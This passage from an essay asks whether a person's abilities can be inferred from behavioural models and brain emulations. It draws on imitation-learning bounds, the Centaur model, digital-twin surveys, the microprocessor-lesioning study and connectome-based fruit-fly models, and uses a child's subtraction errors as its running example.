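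Suppose the imitator has two hypotheses about our pupil, that she subtracts correctly and that she takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column. Both predict 53 for 87 − 34, so the imitator writes 53. For 205 − 68, the first predicts 137 and the second 263. Each answer has a probability of zero under one of the hypotheses, so the imitator asks the pupil. She says 263, which rules out the first hypothesis, and the imitator can then do her sums without asking again. If the hypotheses allowed for slips, it would need to ask a few more times.

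Let $\theta_t$ be the probability that the imitator asks at step $t$, $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of possible actions, and $w$ the weight that the true hypothesis had at the start. A setting $\alpha$ controls how unlikely a hypothesis must become before the imitator ignores it. Cohen and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^{\,3}\right]\;\le\;\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

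Each step at which the imitator asks with probability one half adds an eighth to the sum, so it cannot keep asking that often for ever if the total is finite. They also prove that, with a probability of at least $1-\alpha/w$, the true hypothesis always stays among those the imitator takes seriously. As long as it does, the imitator's own choices get closer to the demonstrator's over time. A further theorem shows that events, such as accidents, that would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remain unlikely with the imitator, provided that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

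The guarantee is that the imitator should not cause events that the demonstrator would never have caused, but it may still fail to cause some events that she would have. An imitator of a good chess player would avoid moves that she would never make, but it might play her rarest and most brilliant moves less often than she does. Those moves matter most to anyone who wants to infer the most a person can do.

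In a toy example, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, who leave if the recommendations stop suiting them. There are 531,441 hypotheses about how she chooses. Cohen and colleagues ran the program twenty times for 32,768 steps each. In each run the clients needed about 12,000 recommendations. The imitator asked the agent about 487 times per run on average, and no client left. This result is far better than the theorem guarantees, since the right-hand side of the formula is about $2\times10^{50}$ if every hypothesis starts with the same weight.

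All of this assumes that one of the hypotheses is exactly true. Cohen and colleagues accept that this will often be unrealistic, because a computer model of a person will always differ from the person. The imitator could include every possible program among its hypotheses, with longer programs getting less weight. But if the shortest true description of our pupil is a million bits long, its starting weight is about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, and the limit on questions grows to more than $2^{4{,}000{,}000}$. The imitator would also need computing time to search through all those programs, which the formula leaves out. The theorem therefore shows that imitation is possible in principle, but not that it is feasible, and it is compatible with everything that van Rooij and colleagues actually proved.

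### Predicting people in experiments

Neither theorem settles whether a machine can feasibly learn human behaviour, so we have to look at attempts to do it. One of the most ambitious is Centaur, a model that Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. They collected the results of 160 psychology experiments on gambling, memory, learning and several other subjects, in which about 60,000 people had made more than ten million choices. They rewrote each person's session as plain text, then further trained Llama, a language model made by Meta, to predict each person's next choice.

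The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants to test Centaur on. It gave higher probabilities to these people's actual choices than the original Llama did, and in nearly every experiment it also beat psychologists' specialised models for that kind of task. This test is fairly easy in one respect, since Centaur's training data included thousands of other people doing the same experiments. The researchers therefore also tried it on experiments that differed from its training data. One replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, and another gave people three options instead of two. They also used logical reasoning problems, which the training data did not cover. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the original Llama.

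These results count against the idea that human behaviour is too complicated to learn at all. Centaur did far better than chance at predicting the behaviour of people who were not in its training data, and at predicting behaviour in some new kinds of task. Van Rooij and Guest could fairly reply that they made an exception for well-circumscribed tasks, and that psychology experiments are such tasks. A typical experiment offers a few buttons and a clear goal, unlike most situations in life.

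Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues have also questioned what Centaur learned. They tested its short-term memory and found that it could repeat 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven. They also got it to report reaction times of a thousandth of a second, far faster than anyone can press a button. Centaur had learned to predict human choices in the format of its training data, but it had not acquired the limits that shape those choices.

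Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced Centaur's original instructions with misleading ones, such as an order always to give one particular answer. A person would have obeyed, so a model of people should have stopped predicting the answers that participants gave under the original instructions. On some tasks, Centaur still predicted those answers better than established psychological models did. This suggests that it partly relies on patterns in the sequence of choices instead of understanding the task. People in experiments often repeat a choice or alternate between options, and a model can use such habits to predict their answers regardless of what the options mean.

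Centaur reads all of a person's earlier choices before it predicts the next one, which makes such shortcuts particularly effective. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues instead had Centaur act as a participant from beginning to end, so that it saw only its own earlier choices. Its behaviour then differed systematically from people's, although it had predicted their choices well one at a time. Similarly, a forecaster who always says that tomorrow's weather will be like today's is often right, but would make every day the same when simulating a whole year.

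### Simulating one person at a time

Centaur learned from about 180 choices per participant, and the researchers pooled the participants' data. To simulate a particular person, we need to know much more about her. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. They gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to respond as that person would to a large social survey, a personality test and some economic games. The participants also responded to these themselves, and again two weeks later.

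The simulations matched about 69% of people's answers to the social survey. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched only about 81% of their own answers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 85%, the result most news reports repeated. This adjustment is reasonable because a simulation can't be expected to match a person's answers better than she does herself. Simulations given only people's age, sex, race and political views scored about 71% on the adjusted measure, so the interviews made the predictions more accurate.

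Later studies of "digital twins" seem to contradict this. Olivier Toubia and colleagues asked about 2,000 Americans some 500 questions each and used the answers to build a simulation of each person. Measured by Park and colleagues' method, the twins did just as well, matching people's answers about 88% as accurately as people reproduced their own. But when Tianyi Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies with the twins and the people they represented, the correlation between a twin's answers and the person's averaged only about 0.2 over 164 outcomes. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation between people.

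Both results can be right because they measure different things. Suppose 70% of people answer yes to a question, and people give the same answer two weeks later 80% of the time. A simulation that predicts yes for everybody will match 70% of the answers, which is about 88% of the rate at which people match themselves. But it uses no information about any individual, and its predictions have no correlation with people's answers because they never vary. A high match rate may therefore come mostly from information about how people answer in general. A correlation excludes that information and measures how well the simulation distinguishes people who give higher answers from those who give lower ones.

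The choice of questions also matters. Park and colleagues also reported correlations much higher than 0.2 for personality, even allowing for their adjustment for people's inconsistency. But someone who talks about her life for two hours reveals a lot about her personality, and a personality score averages many answers, which removes much of the noise. Peng and colleagues tested their twins on new experiments, often about things that the original 500 questions had not covered. Detailed information about a person improved the twin's ability to rank her against other people, but hardly improved its predictions of her exact answers. The twins were also more alike than the people they represented.

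The correlations are more relevant for inferring one person's abilities. A twin that has learned what Americans usually say about taxes provides evidence about Americans in general, and it could have learned most of this without any data from the person it models.

### Predicting answers and reproducing an ability

Even a twin that perfectly predicted the person it was modelled on might not have her abilities. Van Rooij and Guest point out that people could predict the tides accurately long before anyone could explain them, and that a table of times and water levels still predicts them well without representing the moon. They argue that a model can likewise predict what people do in an experiment without explaining how they do it. They also distinguish a task, such as pressing a button when a certain letter appears, from a capacity, such as vision or reasoning. People use many capacities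 in each task, so a model that does well on the task may have few of them.

No existing model comes near to predicting people's behaviour in every situation, and the surveys and experiments mostly measure opinions and simple choices. A model that could do so would be much harder to dismiss than a tide table, which works only for its own harbour. By Shieber's argument about memorising, such a model could not be a mere table, and to predict the answers of someone who can solve new problems, it would have to solve them too.

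Another problem with simulations built from language models is that the models already have abilities of their own. Suppose we interview the subtraction pupil for two hours about her family, her friends and her favourite games, then ask a language model to answer as she would. If we set it 205 − 68, it may well write 137, because it can subtract and the interview didn't cover borrowing. Or it may produce a mistake that is plausible for a child of her age but that she would never make. If we added a few of her exercises to the transcript, the model might pick up her faulty rule and write 263. Only this last answer would be evidence about her subtraction, and we would already have that evidence from her exercises.

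To find out whether a simulation has captured a person's ability, we could give both problems that neither has seen. The simulation should solve the problems she solves, fail the ones she fails, and improve when she does, for example after a lesson on borrowing. Existing studies of individuals hardly test this. Park and colleagues' participants had nothing to learn in the two weeks between sessions, so even a perfect score would have reflected what they thought and very little of what they could work out.

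## Whether access to the mechanism removes the ambiguity

One pupil might subtract by counting from the smaller digit in each column to the larger. Another might have memorised the difference between every pair of digits. If neither borrows, they could give identical answers to every subtraction problem. Moore's outside observer could never tell them apart, but someone who could look inside their brains might. Studying an emulation should therefore let us answer some questions about a person that we could not answer from any record of her behaviour.

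### What an experimenter could do with an emulated pupil

Besides restarting an emulation of our pupil and changing her problems, an experimenter could lesion it, which means disabling part of it to see what goes wrong, and read the state of every simulated neuron at every moment. These methods help with different questions about why the pupil writes 263 for 205 − 68:

| Possible explanations | What could separate them |
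|---|---|
| She slipped, or she follows a wrong rule | Restarting her many times from the same state |
| She doesn't understand subtraction, or she does but not on paper | Changing the problem, for example to one with coins |
| She counts from the smaller digit to the larger, or she remembers an answer for each pair | Lesions |
| She never arrives at 137, or she does but writes 263 to annoy the teacher | Reading her neurons |
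| She subtracts badly, or she does something else well | None of these |

If she has memorized that 5 and 8 give 3, as people memorize their times tables, damage to a few neurons might cause errors with that pair but not the others. If she counts, damage that makes her lose count should cause more errors with 1 and 9, which are eight steps apart, than with 5 and 6.

To find out whether she secretly arrives at 137, the experimenter could record her neurons while she gets 137 with coins, look for activity that goes with that answer, and check for the same activity while she writes 263. This assumes the activity has something to do with the answer, which is hard to establish.

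Even a complete account of how her brain carries out the procedure would not show whether she subtracts badly or does something else well, because it would fit both descriptions.

A circuit that gives a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high computes "and" if a high voltage stands for 1, but "or" if a low voltage stands for 1. We can't tell which by measuring the circuit more precisely, although we can usually work it out from the keyboard and screen it is connected to. Armstrong and Mindermann's girl who hates right answers and pursues her aims backwards raises the same problem, because a signal in her brain could stand for either a reward or a penalty.

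### A chip that researchers could test completely

Nobody can yet do these experiments on a person, but Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, did something similar with a computer chip, the MOS 6502. The chip powered the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. Another group had already photographed its surface under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors are connected. The resulting simulation can run the original games while recording the voltage on every wire, which produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

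Engineers know exactly how this chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check whether the methods of neuroscience would lead to the right description. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers and storing the result. Its adder contains one-bit adders that each add two binary digits and produce a result and a carry, like one column of a sum done by hand. Each one-bit adder is made of logic gates, which are simpler circuits of a few transistors each.

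Jonas and Kording used three games as examples of behaviour: *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. The simulation was too slow to play them for long, so they studied the chip as it started each game.

They first lesioned the chip by disabling one transistor at a time. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two. Each transistor does something simple, such as forming part of an adder, and would probably matter in many other games. But some of the 385 might be mistaken for *Donkey Kong* transistors by a researcher who knew nothing about the chip.

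Jonas and Kording then looked for transistors whose activity varied with what was on the screen, as neuroscientists do with cells in the visual system. A few responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel, although the researchers knew that the ones they examined had no direct role in setting it. Averaging activity across small areas of the chip produced rhythms much like brain waves, but these were only a by-product of the computation.

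Some of the methods found real features of the chip, but these features don't show that the chip can add. One method tested whether past activity in one area helped predict activity in another. It correctly showed that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect the accumulator, which holds results. But in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns. Two of these followed the chip's clock, and another followed its switching between reading and writing memory.

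The researchers had a perfect simulation and complete data, yet they could not work out the chip's organisation from them. One reason is that starting a game uses many parts of the chip at once, so disabling a transistor shows whether the game needs it but not what it contributes. The chip is also organised in levels, from transistors up to adders and registers, and the method that found the six patterns could not represent these levels.

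### Whether better experiments would help

Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that neuroscientists were divided over these results. Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He said that a chip can run any program without changing its wiring, whereas a brain changes its connections when it learns. Brains also contain spare circuits that can take over when others fail. Anthony Zador was more sympathetic and agreed that current methods might never show how the brain computes.

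The differences Sejnowski describes are real, but most would make a brain harder to analyse. If a spare circuit can take over from a damaged one, a lesion may have no visible effect even though the damaged part normally does important work. Jonas and Kording also point out that the chip has only one type of transistor and always does the same thing in the same situation, while a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron and a good deal of randomness.

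A better reply is that the experiments in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* were poorly chosen. The paper itself suggests that lesions might have revealed more if the chip had repeated one arithmetic operation at every step. Neuro4ML, a course on neuroscience and machine learning, gives the example of recording and disturbing transistors only while a player tries to move left. It also suggests disabling several transistors at once. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* argues more generally that researchers need precise hypotheses and carefully designed tasks, because collecting neural data alone will not show them how a brain produces behaviour.

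The pupil shows how much a careful task can help. She would answer 53 to both 87 − 34 and 84 − 37, because the digits in each column differ by the same amounts. She may not notice that the 4 is too small to take 7 from, or she may notice, not know what to do and swap the digits to get past the problem. Her answers are the same either way. But if she notices, something different should happen in her brain at the units column of 84 − 37, so the experimenter would know where and when to look. A teacher could use the result to decide whether to show her the problem first or go straight to the solution.

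The experimenter could design this comparison only because she knew which sums require borrowing. Likewise, Jonas and Kording think it might be possible to find the chip's adder, but only for someone who already understood binary numbers well and could control the inputs to that part of the chip. They say a correct hypothesis would be fairly easy to test, but the number of possible models of the brain is enormous. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* argues that an engineer could study the chip one module at a time and then put the descriptions together, but nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether it has a hierarchy of them at all.

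*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proposes a stricter test of understanding. Researchers must be able to predict the smallest changes that would turn a circuit's behaviour into a desired one. The changes have to be small because anyone could get the desired behaviour by replacing the whole circuit. By this standard, a neuroscientist who could make our pupil borrow correctly by altering a few connections would understand how she subtracts.

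I think this is a good test because it is hard to pass by collecting correlations. But the researcher chooses the desired behaviour. Someone who understood the girl's brain that well could presumably also make her answer 5 to every addition with a number above 56, as the rule of quus requires. They could learn from her brain how to make either change, but not which one was an improvement.

### Different circuits with the same activity

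So far we have assumed that the emulation is accurate. Its builders will probably have to estimate many properties of its neurons by adjusting them until the model behaves like the brain, and several quite different settings may produce that behaviour.

The best-known evidence comes from a small circuit that controls part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic* describes a standard model of it, with three cells connected by seven synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects another. The cells fire in bursts, in a repeating order. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of the three-cell circuit, varying the strengths of the synapses and the properties of the cells. They found that very different settings could produce almost indistinguishable rhythms.

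Later work indicates how different the settings can be. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, researchers assembled a set of model circuits whose cells all started and stopped firing in the same order and with similar timing. Seven of the fifteen parameters still varied over more than 94% of the range the researchers allowed.

*Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that a circuit has many more parameters than its output has features, so many settings must lead to the same output, just as many sets of three numbers add up to ten. But it points out that disturbing two circuits can reveal differences that their normal activity hides. For example, injecting current into a rhythmic circuit may shift its timing by an amount that depends on the strength of particular connections.

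This ambiguity is often harmless. Two girls can subtract by the same method using rather different neurons, just as Marr's child and cash register can add in the same way using very different parts. Someone who wants to know the method does not need to know which neurons carry it out.

It matters much more to anyone who wants to idealise the emulation. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, which studies a model of the crab circuit with 31 adjustable parameters, notes that neural systems can withstand some changes and be highly sensitive to others. Giving a person more memory, or a hundred years to think, is a very large change. Suppose two emulations of our pupil have different settings but both write 263 today. After a month of practice, one might discover borrowing, while the other gets stuck or has a seizure. Their match to her classroom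 behaviour would not be enough to tell us which to believe. We would have to compare them with the real girl in many conditions, and nobody could do that for a brain with more memory than hers.

### What a wiring diagram leaves open

A connectome is a complete map of a brain's neurons and the synapses between them. To make one, researchers preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from image to image. A connectome rules out many models of the brain, but it does not determine what the neurons do.

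Suppose the map shows ten synapses from neuron A to neuron B, and B fires when its voltage rises by 5 millivolts. If each synapse adds 0.3 millivolts, a signal from A raises B's voltage by 3 millivolts and B doesn't fire. If each adds 0.6, the voltage rises by 6 and B fires. The map is the same in both cases, but briefly recording B while A is active would distinguish them.

Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied this problem with artificial networks. They treated one network as the brain, gave a second the same connections but different neuron properties, and tried to make the second behave like the first. The shared wiring often did little to ensure that the neurons inside the two networks behaved alike. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* summarises their result as showing that recordings from a small subset of the neurons can remove the ambiguity. This is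 encouraging because nobody would have to record a whole brain, but it depends on accurate wiring and on model neurons of roughly the right kind.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled the motion-detecting part of a fruit fly's visual system, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types. The connectome supplied the connections, and they assumed that neurons of the same type have the same properties, which left only 734 unknown numbers. They filled these gaps by training the model to detect movement in film clips, without using any recordings from living flies.

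They did this 50 times and got 50 models with different settings. They then compared the ten best at detecting motion with the results of 26 earlier studies of real flies. For 32 cell types, experiments had already established whether the cell responds more to light getting brighter or darker. The models' median prediction was right for all 32, and the best model was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted which cells respond to particular directions of movement. Models with the right wiring but random settings did well on brightness and badly on direction, so training was essential for predicting direction.

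This is impressive, but the researchers had to assume what the circuit was for. That is reasonable for a fly's motion detectors, since flies clearly detect motion, but it would be a serious mistake with our pupil. Suppose we knew only her wiring, assumed it was for subtraction, and adjusted the unknown settings until the model subtracted correctly. The model would answer 137. We would have built the correct procedure into the model before finding out what she does, and might then report that we had discovered that procedure in her brain.

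### A fly's brain from its wiring

A second fly model, from *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024), covers nearly the whole brain and makes no assumption about what the brain is for. Each of its 127,400 neurons adds up the signals it receives and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The effect of one neuron on another depends on how many synapses connect them and whether those synapses excite or inhibit. The researchers fitted only one number, the strength of a single synapse, and used it for the whole brain.

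The researchers tested the model mainly on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. The model predicted that 11 of 106 types of neuron would trigger part of this movement. The researchers then bred flies in which they could switch on each type with light, and 10 of the 11 triggered it. Of the other 95 types, which the model predicted would not, 4 caused some movement.

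The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106, or 95%. Always predicting no movement would have been right for 92 of them, or 87%, so the 95% overstates how good the model is. Getting 10 out of 11 predictions of movement right is much harder to explain by luck. When the researchers shuffled the strengths of the connections, sugar activated the feeding neuron in only 1 of 100 simulations, whereas with the real wiring it did so in every simulation.

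The model's failures are also informative. Switching on a type of neuron called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but does nothing in the model. Phantom inhibits a neuron that inhibits a third one, which helps to trigger feeding. In a living fly, switching on Phantom probably frees the third neuron to fire. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so Phantom has nothing to inhibit. Another type, Usnea, seems to rely on chemical signals that the model leaves out. If a purely behavioural model made the same mistakes, its makers would know far less about what to fix.

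### What exists now

Nobody has emulated a human brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes work on both mice and humans as still at the proof-of-concept stage. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Some supercomputer simulations approach the human brain in size, but they test what the hardware can do and do not reproduce any particular person's brain.

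Recording the activity of living brains is even further behind. No one has recorded individual firings from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The most complete recordings cover about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish and half of the nervous system in the worm *C. elegans*, but they are usually too slow to catch individual firings. Zanichelli and colleagues add that recordings alone often cannot determine a model's parameters, and recommend experiments that switch neurons on and off. They also think nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation would need.

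In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced what its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors", according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. A video showed a virtual fly walking, cleaning itself and feeding. Shiu now works at Eon. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* pointed out that the company had published only the brain model from his 2024 paper and had not yet released the new part, which connects the model to a body.

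DigitalToo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) explains that every 15 milliseconds, the system turns events in the virtual world, such as contact with food, into currents in the model's sensory neurons. Activity spreads through the brain, and a few output neurons then control the body. For example, two types make it turn, and another sets its forward speed. The step-by-step leg movements come from movement patterns in the body model. In Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario*, Eon's Michael Andregg acknowledges that the team linked the brain's signals to these patterns because the original scan left out the rest of the fly's body, so they could not trace the real motor neurons. The accuracy figures of 91% and 95% in news reports seem to come from tests of the 2024 brain model, which had no body.

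Realistic walking is therefore poor evidence that the virtual fly has a fly's brain. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Bingni Brunton, John Tuthill and colleagues demonstrated this by connecting the wiring of a worm to the body of a fly, using an artificial network trained to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The result walked very realistically, although worms have no legs. They conclude that the exercise taught them nothing about either animal. Eon's system differs because it uses a fly's brain and a few output neurons that are known to affect movement. But the comparison shows that a good test would be to shuffle the wiring of the virtual fly's brain and see whether it still finds its food. If it did, the wiring would not explain its success.

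By September 2026, a newer connectome that includes the fly's nerve cord had inspired demonstrations in which virtual flies played video games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined several of them in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) and writes that "we have not uploaded flies". The fly that played the rhythm game *Beat Saber* had been trained on one song, could not play others and made little use of what it saw. He says that making a complete loop from sensation to movement work in an intact connectome is still a research problem.

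### From a working copy to a general ability

Even a perfect copy of a mechanism would not show which of its behaviours are mistakes. The simulated 6502 runs games correctly, but it should also reproduce the real chip's faults. One of the chip's instructions is supposed to read two neighbouring cells of memory, which is divided into blocks of 256 cells. If the first cell is at the end of a block, the chip should read the second from the start of the next block, but it fails to carry a 1 in the address and returns to the start of the same block. Nothing about the transistors involved marks this as a fault. Programmers call it one because they know what the instruction is for, and the designers of a later version of the chip corrected it.

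An emulation of our pupil would also write 263, but it could help us find an ability that her written work conceals. Suppose the same neurons are active when she counts coins and notices that 263 can't be right, when she notices a spelling mistake, and when she regrets a move in chess. If disabling them stopped her noticing all three mistakes, we would have some evidence that she has a general ability to recognise her own mistakes, and we would know that she rarely uses it in written arithmetic. Nobody knows whether human brains have a part like this, or whether people notice different kinds of mistakes in unrelated ways.

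The fly emulations could not provide even a simple example, because they do not learn. Eon's model has no plasticity, meaning that its connections do not change with experience, so its fly cannot form long-term memories. An emulated pupil with the same limitation would keep writing 263 whatever her teacher said. To study how she tackles new kinds of problem, we would need an emulation that also reproduced how her brain changes.

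The emulation of the girl would learn as she does, including picking up wrong rules from correct examples, like VanLehn's pupils who always borrowed from the leftmost column. Children who learn to borrow correctly also settle on a simple rule that fits their examples, so the same tendency may produce both the correct rule and the wrong one. An engineer who wanted to remove the girl's errors but keep her ability to learn might find that the same connections were responsible for both.
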